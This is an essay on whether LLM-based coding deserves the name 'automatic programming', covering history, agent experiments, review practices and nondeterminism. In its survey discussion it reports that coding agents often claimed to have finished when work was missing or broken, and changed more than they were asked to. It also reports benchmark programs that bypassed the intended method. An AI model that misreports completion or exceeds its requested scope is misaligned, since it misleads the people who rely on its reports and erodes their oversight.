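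### Brooks and the exceptions

Fred Brooks (1986) repeated Parnas's argument a year later in *No Silver Bullet*, a much-read essay on why software is hard to build. He changed "then available" in the quotation to "presently available", and the 2026 blog post *Let's talk about LLMs* quotes his version. Brooks took Parnas to be implying that people used the term "for glamor and not semantic content". He summarized Parnas as saying that people usually have to specify the method of solution and not just the problem, but he left out Parnas's reason, which was inefficiency.

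Brooks allowed some exceptions. Generators for sorting programs worked well, and so did some systems for differential equations, which examined the problem, chose a method from a library and generated the program. He thought these problems had three things in common:

- A few parameters describe the problem.
- People already know many methods of solving it.
- Analysis has produced explicit rules for choosing a method to suit the parameters.

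Sorting meets all three conditions. A few facts describe the job, as they did for Holberton's generator, and programmers have studied which methods suit which cases. A payroll program fails the first condition because it depends on many rules specific to one company. Brooks found it "hard even to imagine" how anyone could extend the technique to ordinary software.

Database queries are another exception, though Brooks did not list them. In a query, the user specifies which data they want, and the database system determines how to find it. Query languages are higher-level languages, so they fit Parnas's claim about the name. But his dilemma does not apply to them, since people use them every day without describing an algorithm. Parnas could therefore be wrong about what such systems can do even if he is right about what the term means.

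### Examples, evolution and logic

Rich and Waters describe one small program in several notations, so their example is a convenient test of Parnas's history. The program reads a piece of text and returns the value of the octal (base 8) number it contains, or −1 if it contains none.

A specification in logic can state that every digit of the text must be correctly represented in the value, without giving a way to calculate that value. Rich and Waters also wrote the program in SETL, a "very high level" language with sets and phrases such as "for all" and "exists". Most of the logical conditions carried over almost directly, but the one linking the digits to the value contained no method, so they had to add the steps of multiplying each digit by the right power of 8 and summing the results. For the text "124" this gives 64 + 16 + 4, or 84.

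This is close to the choice Parnas described. SETL also supports his worry about speed, since its compiler was only moderately good at producing efficient code. Programmers could tell the compiler how to store particular sets, but they often found it hard to know what to recommend. Synthesis from logic fits his thesis fairly well if one accepts logic as a programming language and proof search as a way of implementing it.

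Programming from examples does not fit the description "programming in a higher-level language" well. For the same task, the user might specify that "132" gives 90 and "2.6" gives −1. Such pairs leave open what should happen when a number starts with a plus sign, or when the text contains two numbers. The rules of a higher-level language determine what a program does in such cases, whereas a system that works from examples has to guess. The approach failed on larger programs because the guessing became unmanageable, so Parnas's dilemma does not explain this failure either. A defender of Parnas could reply that the systems that did work had built-in, strong assumptions about the kind of program wanted. Rich and Waters considered such a system "essentially a special kind of program generator".

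Genetic programming is even harder to fit to the thesis, because the user supplies only tests and a way of scoring the results. If the tests were called a very high-level language, any input to a computer would count as a language, and the thesis could never be wrong.

In *Automatic Programming*, Gordon Novak of the University of Texas avoids this problem with a looser definition, writing that "automatic" has historically meant "more automatic than current practice". Like Parnas, Novak makes the term's meaning depend on when it is used, but the definition doesn't require a higher-level language, so it covers generating programs from examples or by evolution as well as compiling them. It therefore fits the term's history better, though it doesn't specify how much more automatic a system has to be.

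### English as the next language

Many people who write about LLMs have reached Parnas's conclusion, often without mentioning him. On 24 January 2023 Andrej Karpathy wrote, "The hottest new programming language is English". Haldar quotes the line in *LLMs are compilers* and argues that an LLM translates English into a high-level language much as a compiler translates C++ into assembly. George Hotz, a programmer known for his work on self-driving cars, makes the same comparison in *ai coding* (2025), but as a complaint. He writes that the prompt is the code and that the person typing it is still programming, in a language poorly suited to the job.

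Grady Booch of IBM, one of the creators of UML, is more optimistic. In an early 2026 interview, The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering*, he described AI coding tools as another rise in abstraction, "akin to what was happening with compilers" in their early days. He told developers, "Your tools are changing, but your problems are not". Martin Fowler, who writes on software design, accepts only part of the comparison. *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* quotes him as saying that the change is as big as the one from assembly to FORTRAN, but also moves programmers "sideways into non-determinism".

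The most detailed case comes from Gabriella Gonzalez, in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). Gonzalez examined Symphony, a program for managing coding agents that OpenAI presented as generated from a specification. The specification turned out to contain lists of database fields, passages of pseudocode and formulas such as this one for the delay before retrying a failed job:

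```
delay = min(10000 * 2^(attempt - 1), agent.max_retry_backoff_ms)
```

In other words, the wait is 10 seconds after the first failure, 20 after the second and 40 after the third, up to a limit that is normally five minutes. This is an algorithm, and whoever wrote it was programming in Parnas's sense. Even with this much detail, the specification did not reliably produce a working program. When Gonzalez asked a coding agent to build Symphony in the language Haskell, the result had several bugs, and after repairs it still made no progress on a simple test job.

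However, Gonzalez also reports that the specification was one-sixth the size of the program OpenAI supplied with it. FORTRAN programs were shorter than their machine code by a similar factor, and people still found them worth writing. Symphony is good evidence that a detailed specification is a kind of program, but weaker evidence that writing one saves no work.

*Is a codeless future an illusion?* (2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, goes further and argues that a prompt with all ambiguity removed is source code "by definition", whatever it looks like. That may be so, but the argument does not cover the more common case, in which people describe the parts they care about and accept what the LLM supplies for the rest.

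English may not be the best name for the new language either. *What Is Code?* (2026), an article on Fowler's website, describes the design of a database feature called snapshot isolation, which lets people read consistent data while others are changing it. A description in plain English was too vague and the Java code was too long to follow, so the author wrote a page in a notation between the two. The article recommends building a precise vocabulary in a project's own code and then using an LLM as an English-language interface to it. A programmer who works this way relies on definitions in the code as much as on English.

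### Requests that leave out the method

Other writers think that something more basic has changed. *Liberating Logic in the Age of AI* (2025) says that turning a natural-language description of a problem into a working solution is "already a reality". O'Reilly's *the end of programming as we know it* describes people who cannot program getting useful prototypes by asking for them in plain English. In Conffab's *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated* (2026), an engineer with decades of experience writes that until late 2025 they largely agreed that a precise enough specification is just code. They had watched fourth-generation languages and low-code tools fail to replace programmers.

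Such requests do seem to escape Parnas's dilemma. Suppose somebody asks for a program that checks whether any two numbers in a list add up to 100. The obvious method is to try every pair, which for 10,000 numbers means nearly 50 million additions. A faster method goes through the list once, keeping a record of the numbers already seen and checking it for the one that would complete the sum. The request mentions neither method. Parnas would have expected something like the slow one, but the fast one is a standard exercise, and an LLM can write it without being told to.

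Tests of speed mostly support this for small problems. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 current LLMs on 99 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. It used problems on which slow solutions by the site's users took many times as long as fast ones, so a poor choice of method should show in the running time. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 99.7 per cent of its tasks at the first attempt, and correct programs from the other models took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long to run as its own. On ten heavier programs the range was 1.2 to 3.6. *PerfArena* had no human solutions for comparison, but LeetCode rejects programs that exceed its time limits, and 12 of the 13 models passed more than 90 per cent of the time, so methods too slow for those limits must have been rare.

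One of the heavier tests required programs to build a large number of tree-shaped data structures and print a checksum for each group. Four of the LLM programs calculated the checksums with a formula, without building any trees, and ran at least 22 times faster than the fastest program that built them. Rua and colleagues reasonably left these four out of the rankings, because the test was meant to measure tree-building. But for someone who only wanted the right output, the formula was far more efficient than the method the test's designers had in mind.

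Models do less well in comparisons with human programmers, but most of those comparisons used older models. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that in EffiBench, a test of 42 models, the models' code was generally slower than the human reference solutions. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026) reports that code from the best open-source model in that test took 2.59 times as long. In a 2025 comparison cited in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the reference solutions averaged 74 milliseconds and the models' code averaged between 76 and 148.

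Le and colleagues also found that the tests measured speed poorly. Four popular benchmarks, including EffiBench, supply a standard solution and a supposedly faster one for each task. Le and colleagues ran both versions of 1,538 tasks 30 times each, and only 6 per cent of the "faster" versions were reliably faster. Some contained no real improvement, and for others the test inputs were too small to reveal one. A near tie on these benchmarks may therefore hide a real difference in method.

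Large programs are a harder test. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 498 tasks in which agents had to speed up existing projects and achieved less than a quarter of the improvement that experts did. Agents have advanced since then, and speeding up existing code is a different job from writing a program to a specification. None of these studies tested the kind of system Parnas was writing about, which has to meet strict deadlines.

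Still, a program that takes twice as long to run as an expert's is not "woefully inefficient" for most purposes, so Parnas's warning about speed no longer holds for small, self-contained problems. The generalization that Brooks could hardly imagine has also largely happened. His conditions help to explain how, because the text that LLMs learn from contains a huge library of known methods, and training has replaced explicit rules for choosing among them. Hotz and Booch both suggest that this reliance on known methods limits the tools. Hotz thinks English works for common tasks because they are common, and Booch said the tools had learned mostly from problems people had solved many times before.

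Parnas's other objections have lasted better. An LLM cannot supply facts that nobody has, such as how an enemy's decoys will behave, and people still make mistakes when they describe what they want a program to do. Brooks likewise thought the hardest part of building software was "deciding precisely what to build".

So the two readings of LLMs are compatible. English can be the next higher-level language, as Karpathy says, without requiring people to describe an algorithm. *Liberating Logic in the Age of AI* treats natural language as a new "programming abstraction" and also claims that it does away with traditional coding.

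### A label that expires

If Parnas is right about the name, no particular tool can keep it. A new language is higher-level than the ones programmers already use, but once most of them adopt it, as happened with FORTRAN, writing in it is simply programming, and "automatic programming" has to mean something else. Rich and Waters call the goal "a moving target" for this reason. Parnas saw the same thing happen with the term "artificial intelligence". People use it for problems that seem to need human thought, but they stop calling a program intelligent once they understand how it solves such a problem.

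A technique can stop being called "automatic programming" without having succeeded. Many researchers came to prefer "program synthesis" while their systems still worked only on small problems. But if the term stops being used for work with LLMs, success is the more likely reason. Sanfilippo's use of it for careful work with an LLM would then suit a period of transition, and keyle's objection that "It's called programming" would eventually become correct.

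That time may be close at some companies. Rua and colleagues cite Google's reports that AI generated more than 25 per cent of its new code in late 2024 and 75 per cent in 2026. By Novak's formula, asking an LLM for code is already current practice at Google, so only something more automatic would count as automatic programming there.

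## Is programming automatic if a person directs the work?

Programming can be called automatic even when a person directs it, if "automatic" refers to writing the code and not to everything programmers do. People who use LLMs still mostly decide what to build. How often they have to step in while the LLM writes the code varies widely, which is a better reason to hesitate over the word.

### Sanfilippo's definition

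In the January 2026 post that started the argument, on the antirez blog, Sanfilippo introduced "automatic programming" as a name for writing software with AI assistance. He then limited the term to work that aims at high quality and strictly follows the programmer's "vision" of the software, which may cover the whole product or go down to how the LLM should write a certain function. He says the same LLM produces very different software for different people, which is partly why he calls the resulting code his own. His example is Redis. A competent systems programmer could have written almost all of its early code, and he thinks it succeeded because of its ideas.

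The post ends, "Programming is now automatic, vision is not (yet)." "Programming" here seems to mean only producing the code, but a few paragraphs earlier Sanfilippo included the programmer's vision in automatic programming. He therefore uses the term both for a whole way of working, including the person's part, and for the machine's share alone. The complaint about steering is a much stronger objection to the wider use than to the narrower one.

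Sanfilippo contrasts this with vibe coding. In the post on X that coined the term, Karpathy described a kind of coding in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back to the LLM without comment. If the LLM could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. Sanfilippo describes vibe coders as people who ask for something in very general terms, accept the first design the LLM produces, and at most report that it doesn't work. He has no objection to people doing this, and says it "democratizes" making software.

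Karpathy and Sanfilippo describe vibe coding differently. Karpathy's vibe coder ignores the code, while Sanfilippo's leaves the design to the LLM. Someone who planned a program in detail but never read the code would be vibe coding in Karpathy's sense but not in Sanfilippo's. By July, Sanfilippo was recommending something close to this way of working.

### From controlling the code to controlling the ideas

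Sanfilippo was closely involved in his own work with LLMs in early 2026. He spent four months, including many full-time weeks, adding an array data type to Redis, according to the antirez index of posts. He thought he could also have written it in about four months without LLMs, but with them he got much more done in that time. In June, he wrote on antirez that automatic programming sped up some kinds of work dramatically "in the right hands". He had not seen it produce software as well structured and economical as the best handwritten software, though he thought its results were usually better than merely decent code.

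In July he went further in *Control the ideas, not the code*, on the antirez blog, arguing that programmers who control the ideas of their software gain little from looking at the code. He wrote that nobody can properly review 5,000 lines a day, and that LLMs are better at individual functions than at large designs. He therefore argued that the programmer should ask the LLM how a part of the program works and judge whether the design is right. Reading code, he added, also takes time from testing and from deciding how to develop the software next. He would rather write a document that explains each data structure in ordinary language, for later programmers to read before they ask an agent to change anything.

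Another programmer, Matteo Collina, had asked how this fitted with Sanfilippo's practice of checking all the AI-generated code for Redis. Sanfilippo replied that he still checked it, out of respect for users who would open and edit the files by hand, but now thought the effort mostly pointless. For a memory-saving change he was about to submit, he expected the newest LLMs to find more errors than his own review would. This was one very experienced programmer's prediction about code he understood well. He was less sure about young programmers, who may not be able to form a picture of a program without knowing its code.

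The same post shows what he thinks is left for the programmer. His project DwarfStar runs LLMs on a user's own computer, and he says he implemented support for two models "in a completely automated way". But he adds that simply asking for such a program would not have worked, because somebody had to understand the subject, choose the design and know how to make it fast. He also compared DwarfStar's output with that of other systems, some of which had more errors. "Completely automated" therefore describes how he produced the code, but the project still needed him for the rest.

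Less than two weeks later, on the antirez blog, Sanfilippo compared the programmer's role to that of Linus Torvalds, who largely stopped writing code for the Linux kernel to lead the project. Torvalds rarely reads every line of a change. He discusses direction and design with the maintainers of the kernel's parts, whose role Sanfilippo compares to that of the agents. Sanfilippo calls vibe coding "a wrong idea" of automatic programming, because leading a project well takes talent and training.

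The comparison with Torvalds describes Sanfilippo's role well but doesn't help much in deciding whether to call the work automatic. Nobody calls kernel development automatic because Torvalds delegates it. If Sanfilippo's work is automatic, it is because machines do the part he delegates, regardless of how well he directs them.

### The wider use in research

Researchers use the term whether or not a person carefully guides the work. In *Automatic Programming*, Lyu and colleagues apply it to generated code in general and ask when an organization can trust such code enough to add it to its own. One proposal is to automate more of the process by having program-repair tools correct the LLM's code and supply evidence for trusting it, such as passed tests. They also expect programmers to take on new roles, and imagine systems that consult a person at several stages about ambiguous requirements.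 In 2024 they suggested that automatic repair of generated code might be part of programming environments in 2030–35 and beyond, but coding agents that test and correct their own work arrived much sooner.

Some research systems are automatic even by a strict standard. In *Fully Autonomous Programming with Large Language Models*, a person supplies an English description of a task and some sample inputs with their expected outputs. The system then writes a program, runs it, tries to repair any failures and repeats, all without human guidance. It did better than genetic programming, and better than using an LLM's first answer without repairing it.

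Sanfilippo's choice of name looks odd because he reserves "automatic" for the less automatic of his two practices. A vibe coder does very little between the request and the result, while automatic programming, as he describes it, involves "continuous steering". Someone who knew only the everyday meaning of "automatic" would probably swap the two labels.

### Can a steered process be automatic?

In the Hacker News thread *Automatic Programming*, layer8 thought that a process can't be automatic if someone steers it, and falloutx similarly took "automatic" to mean that something happens without intervention. But Havoc pointed out that even someone who vibe codes from a single prompt supplies the intention and tries the result. If any human involvement disqualified a process, almost no programming would count as automatic.

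In everyday usage, "automatic" can describe one part of a task that a person directs. The driver of a car with an automatic transmission still steers, brakes and picks the route, and only the gear changes are automatic. Similarly, a programmer can direct a project while the machine writes the code automatically.

That defense works only if the machine can mostly do its own part. People wouldn't call a transmission automatic if drivers had to inspect each gear change and correct the ones that went wrong. Programming with an LLM can require that kind of attention. A commenter on Sanfilippo's post, keepamovin, had used an LLM to implement a new compression algorithm. The first version was about a hundred times slower than the final one, and keepamovin spent hours guiding the LLM through attempts to speed it up. The LLM suggested some fixes, but the architectural changes came from keepamovin.

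People called the systems of the 1950s automatic programming even though a person had to plan the program for every one of them. jll29's reminder that the term once meant compiling therefore weakens layer8's objection, but only partly, because those programmers did their planning before the machine started. Once the operator had mounted the A-2 compiler's tapes, the machine did its whole share of the job alone. dugmartin's method of writing a long specification and then leaving the coding unattended fits the same pattern. Continuous steering doesn't fit it, and nothing in the 1950s usage shows that people would have called such work automatic. Adams described even the MIT systems as "semi-automatic".

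The ACM committee's 1954 definition is more favorable to Sanfilippo. Under it, the computer helps with planning as well as coding, so a person can still take part. An agent that drafts a plan for a programmer to correct meets this definition better than FORTRAN did.

Other commenters thought the question needed a scale instead of a yes-or-no answer. marmalade2413 pointed to research on levels of automation, and xixixao called Sanfilippo's contrast a false dichotomy, arguing that one project can involve every degree between vibe coding and ordinary coding.

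In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how closely they supervise their coding agents. They first tested a published scale with five roles for the user, from operator to observer, but participants in the trial found it hard to interpret. The final survey instead asked for a rating from 1, for close supervision, to 5, for independent work by the agent. Testing received a 4 or 5 from 53 per cent of respondents, compared with 34 per cent for planning. But some people supervised testing closely, and some let agents plan on their own. Differences between developers accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in the ratings and differences between activities for only 2 per cent, with the rest unexplained.

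Two people can use the same agent for the same kind of job, and one may work much more automatically than the other. Calling both "automatic programming" hides this difference. Sanfilippo's two names at least separate people who care about the design from people who don't, though many developers probably work both ways in the same week.

### Other names, or no new name

keyle, who wanted to say just "programming", noted that carpenters did not rename themselves when they got power tools. noodletheworld expected people to use the plain word once the results were good enough. Sanfilippo half agrees, since the first sentence of his post predicts that writing software with AI will soon be just "the process of writing software". The dispute is mainly about what to say until then.

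Most of the rival names don't claim that anything is automatic, and they differ in what they require of the person. "LLM-assisted programming", mentalgear's preference, requires almost nothing. rellfy's "zen coding" requires specifying everything beforehand and then reviewing every changed line, a standard that Sanfilippo's July advice would not meet. mccoyb suggested "verification engineering", because the skill lies in building checks that show an agent when its output is wrong. At an event about its coding agent Codex, OpenAI used "vibe engineering", which keeps the word "vibe" that Sanfilippo wanted to get away from, for working faster with agents while people remain accountable for every line they release.

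### A compiler written by 16 agents

Coding agents have done large amounts of work with little human direction when someone could build good enough tests. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini, describes an experiment at Anthropic from early 2026. Sixteen agents running the LLM Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor and passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

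Carlini specified that the compiler should have no outside dependencies, be compatible with the established compiler GCC and be able to compile Linux. He fixed some points of the design but gave no details on how to implement them. The agents chose their own tasks. Each claimed a task by writing a small file, so that no other agent would take it, then did the work, merged it with the others' changes and started again. Carlini left them no way to ask him questions.

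He put most of his effort into the checking. He collected test suites and watched for mistakes that called for new tests. Late in the project, the agents kept breaking old features while adding new ones, so he built a system that tested each change more strictly. When the agents began compiling Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. He then had GCC compile most of the kernel and gave the new compiler only a random selection of files. If the kernel failed, the new compiler had mishandled something in those files, and different agents could look for different bugs.

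Carlini kept changing the conditions under which the agents worked, but he did not direct the code line by line. Writing the code was automatic in a fairly strong sense. The task was unusually suitable, though, because C has a published definition, test suites already existed, and GCC could supply correct answers. Few business programs can be checked against a finished program that does the same job.

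The result also had limits that Carlini could not get the agents to overcome. The compiler relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all optimization switched off. LLMs have improved considerably since then, so these limits are better evidence of what agents could do in early 2026 than of what they can do now. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and concluded that AI automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important (cited in Willison 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). This is close to Sanfilippo's division between programming and vision.

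### Rebuilding GitHub's Copilot agent

GitHub rebuilt its commercial Copilot agent in the language Rust while customers were using it. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, puts the result at 800,000 lines of Rust and says a rewrite this size was not affordable before agents. It took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub introduced the new code piece by piece so that it could keep releasing new versions.

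Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 worth of tokens. Engineer's Codex (2026) lists it in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* among several recent rewrites, including that of the programming tool Bun, and argues that AI has changed the economics of software engineering.

In a rewrite like this, the old program provides much of the specification, because the new one is supposed to behave the same way. People at GitHub had already decided most of what the software should do when they built the original. They left the agents to write the Rust code, and checked it with automated tests and human review.

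The size of the job suggests that the tests did much of the checking. InfoQ reports 128 pull requests, proposed changes that a team can review before accepting. If these contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, and the reviewers would have had to read about 11,000 lines every working day. Even a team sharing the work could hardly read that much carefully.

A smaller team at OpenAI started without an existing program. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes how three engineers directed Codex for five months to build a repository of about a million lines. They merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. The repository's size implies that each engineer was responsible for around 3,000 new lines a day on average, not far from the 5,000 that Sanfilippo considers impossible to review.

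### Who still reads the code

Records from an ordinary software business show the same pattern as the experiments and showpiece projects, which may not be typical. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 their company set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored, and output per developer had roughly doubled.

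Reviewers could not keep up, and the share of pull requests that a colleague reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Much of the remaining human review was brief. The share of pull requests with at least one reviewer comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, and about half got an approval with no comment.

These figures leave out what the developers who submitted the changes did themselves. Some may have planned each change closely and read all of it before a colleague saw it, and reviewers who approved a change without comment may still have read it carefully. He and colleagues measured how much people used the tools, not how closely they guided them. But the company had clearly handed much of the checking to machines, as well as most of the writing.

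Quality did not drop suddenly. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, and developers who used AI did not have to undo more of theirs. Sanfilippo could cite this in support of reading less code, but the evidence is fairly weak, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because counts of undone changes miss many defects, and code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may well have moved more slowly.

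Surveys suggest that about half of developers read most of the code that AI generates for them. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026, and 52 per cent said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code. Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and found that 48 per cent always checked AI-assisted code before committing it, although 96 per cent did not fully trust it. People may overstate how careful they are, and Wu and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative sample. In their survey, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have agreed with this while also saying that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, as Sanfilippo does for Redis.

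Fully unattended work was still unusual. In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, only 6 per cent said they let agents work for long periods without intervening, on both simple and complex tasks. Most of Wu and colleagues' respondents watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. They also had to approve some of the agent's actions, such as running a command or opening a file with passwords in it, but they did this less carefully. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, so an agent can work more automatically than its user's code review suggests.

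The reasons people gave for stepping in partly support Sanfilippo's advice about ideas. The most common reason, mentioned by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. A wrong or overcomplicated approach was mentioned by 54 per cent, and 51 per cent said the agent had changed more than they had asked. A programmer can notice many of these problems by asking about the design. But 41 per cent also said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and asking an agent about its design is a poor way to discover this.

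## Is determinism what separates compilers and generators from LLMs?

Determinism separates compilers and generators from LLMs less than many programmers suppose. Operators can set up an LLM to give the same output every time for the same prompt, and a compiler's output sometimes varies for the same source code. The larger difference is that a compiler's source language has defined meanings, which the compiled program must follow, whereas nobody has defined what every English request means. Programmers therefore have better grounds for not reading a compiler's output than for not reading an LLM's, even when the LLM's output is repeatable.

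*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the usual argument that determinism separates compilers from LLMs. Its author had met developers who expected that nobody would need to look at code again, and who made the familiar comparison with early resistance to high-level languages. The post replies that they overlook determinism, which it says matters more than the level of abstraction. It also stresses that compilers translate faithfully and that LLMs do not guarantee this, but faithfulness is a different property from determinism. *I still care about the code*, a memo on Martin Fowler's website, similarly combines two properties when it contrasts a compiler's "repeatable, predictable output" with that of LLMs, which it calls "inferrers".

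### Four properties under one word

People who call compilers deterministic may have any of these in mind:

- Repeatability means that the same input always gives the same output. Strictly, this is all that "deterministic" means.
- Meaning preservation means that the output behaves only as the input allows.
- A defined input language has published rules that determine what every valid input means.
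- Stability means that a small change to the input causes only a small change in the output.

Whether a tool is repeatable is separate from whether it preserves meaning. A compiler that turned every plus sign into a subtraction would be repeatable, but its output would be wrong. One that picked registers at random could produce different machine code each time, but every version would still compute the same result. Preserving meaning does require a defined input language, because nobody can check that a program has kept the meaning of its source if the source has no definite meaning.

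Compilers are not especially stable. Backus recalls that the same `DO` statement could produce no instructions in one FORTRAN program and many, in several places, in another. Template generators are more stable, as the shop's new telephone field showed. Programmers tolerate instability in compilers because they edit the source and seldom look at the output. Instability matters much more to someone who has to read the output after every change.

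### Why an LLM's output varies

An LLM produces text by repeating one step. From the text so far, it calculates a score for every token it knows, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a token by chance according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text, and the step begins again. The probabilities come from this formula:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum covers every token. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favor the highest-scoring tokens.

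Suppose an LLM is writing the Python program that adds two numbers and has just produced `a =`. Suppose also, for simplicity, that only three tokens can come next, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The first token therefore has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, which makes the first token more likely.

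| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Output for 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `float` | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 5.0 |
| `int` | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 5 |
| `input` | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 23 |

The last column assumes that the program reads the second number the same way as the first. With `input` alone, Python treats what the user types as text, so the plus sign joins the two digits. One random choice can therefore determine whether the program works.

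Later tokens also depend on earlier ones, so a different choice near the beginning can change the rest of the program. Small chances of a different choice add up over many tokens. If the most likely token had a 99 per cent chance at every step, a 100-token program would consist entirely of most likely tokens only about 37 per cent of the time.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score. This removes the deliberate randomness, and the output ought to be repeatable. (Not every model offers the setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 did not let users choose a temperature.)

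In practice the output still varies because of rounding. Computers round the result of each addition to a fixed number of digits, so the order of the additions can matter. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The result is 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. An LLM adds long lists of numbers to get each score, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher.

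Thinking Machines argues that the usual operations in an LLM fix the order of calculations in advance, even though a graphics processor has many cores working at once that may finish in a different order each time. Many people blame the hardware for changing the order of calculations, but a processor that repeats the same large multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same numbers each time.

An LLM can give the same request slightly different scores mainly because the number of other people using the service varies. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the batch is larger when the server is busier. When the batch is large, each core can add up the numbers for one request by itself. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits one sum among several cores and adds their subtotals at the end. This changes the order of the additions, which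 can slightly change the scores.

To measure the effect, the company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

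The company then rewrote the three kinds of operation that involve long sums, so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch. For example, the new code always cuts a list of 1,000 numbers into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of the new code took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26, though the company had not tried hard to optimize it. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported similar results for SGLang, a widely used program for running LLMs. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode gave only one in every test.

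So an LLM can be repeatable if it runs somewhat more slowly. Customers of commercial services usually can't control this, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a provider may also replace a model with a newer version under the same name. But both problems depend on how companies run LLMs and could change without any change to the models.

### How much the programs differ

In 2023, Ouyang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same programming problems repeatedly to study how the generated code varied. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) calls this the first systematic study and reports that the programs varied in correctness, style and complexity. Current models are far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023, so the amount of variation found then is mostly of historical interest.

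A newer study, *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026), found that the amount of variation depends heavily on what one counts. It tested LLaDA, a model that fills in many tokens at once over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems. Changing only the numerical precision hardly affected the overall score, which stayed at about 31 per cent. But the output changed for 48 per cent of the problems, and for 6 per cent the result changed between right and wrong. Changes in each direction roughly canceled out, so they barely showed in the overall score. LLaDA's score is low by current standards, and a model that solved nearly every problem would have less room for such changes.

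GPT-5 was more consistent on a different task. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, it wrote test cases for 43 requirements in three separate runs. In each run, about 96 per cent of the test cases were valid, and 33 of the requirements had the same number of valid test cases every time, though the test cases themselves could differ.

An LLM that is perfectly repeatable can still be unstable, responding differently to a slightly different request. One way to measure this, described in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026), is to change a few words in each task a model has solved and count how many it still solves. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) cites several studies in which small changes of wording led to incorrect code. But when *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) tried four wordings of a request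 for test cases, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 46.3 per cent with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. As with HumanEval, though, a steady average doesn't show that the model succeeded on the same cases each time.

An LLM's instability also differs in kind from a compiler's. A small edit to a C program can rearrange the machine code, but it should change the program's behavior only as the edit requires. With an LLM, rewording a request without changing its meaning may change the resulting program's behavior as well as its code.

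### Compilers are not perfectly repeatable either

Compiling the same source code on two computers often produces different files. The compiled program may contain the date or the name of the folder that held the source. Some compilers also decide which parts of a program to speed up by reading a profile, a record of how an earlier version ran, and a new profile can lead to different machine code. Developers of several Linux systems have worked for years to remove such differences, so that anyone who compiles the source and gets exactly the published file can be confident that nobody has tampered with it.

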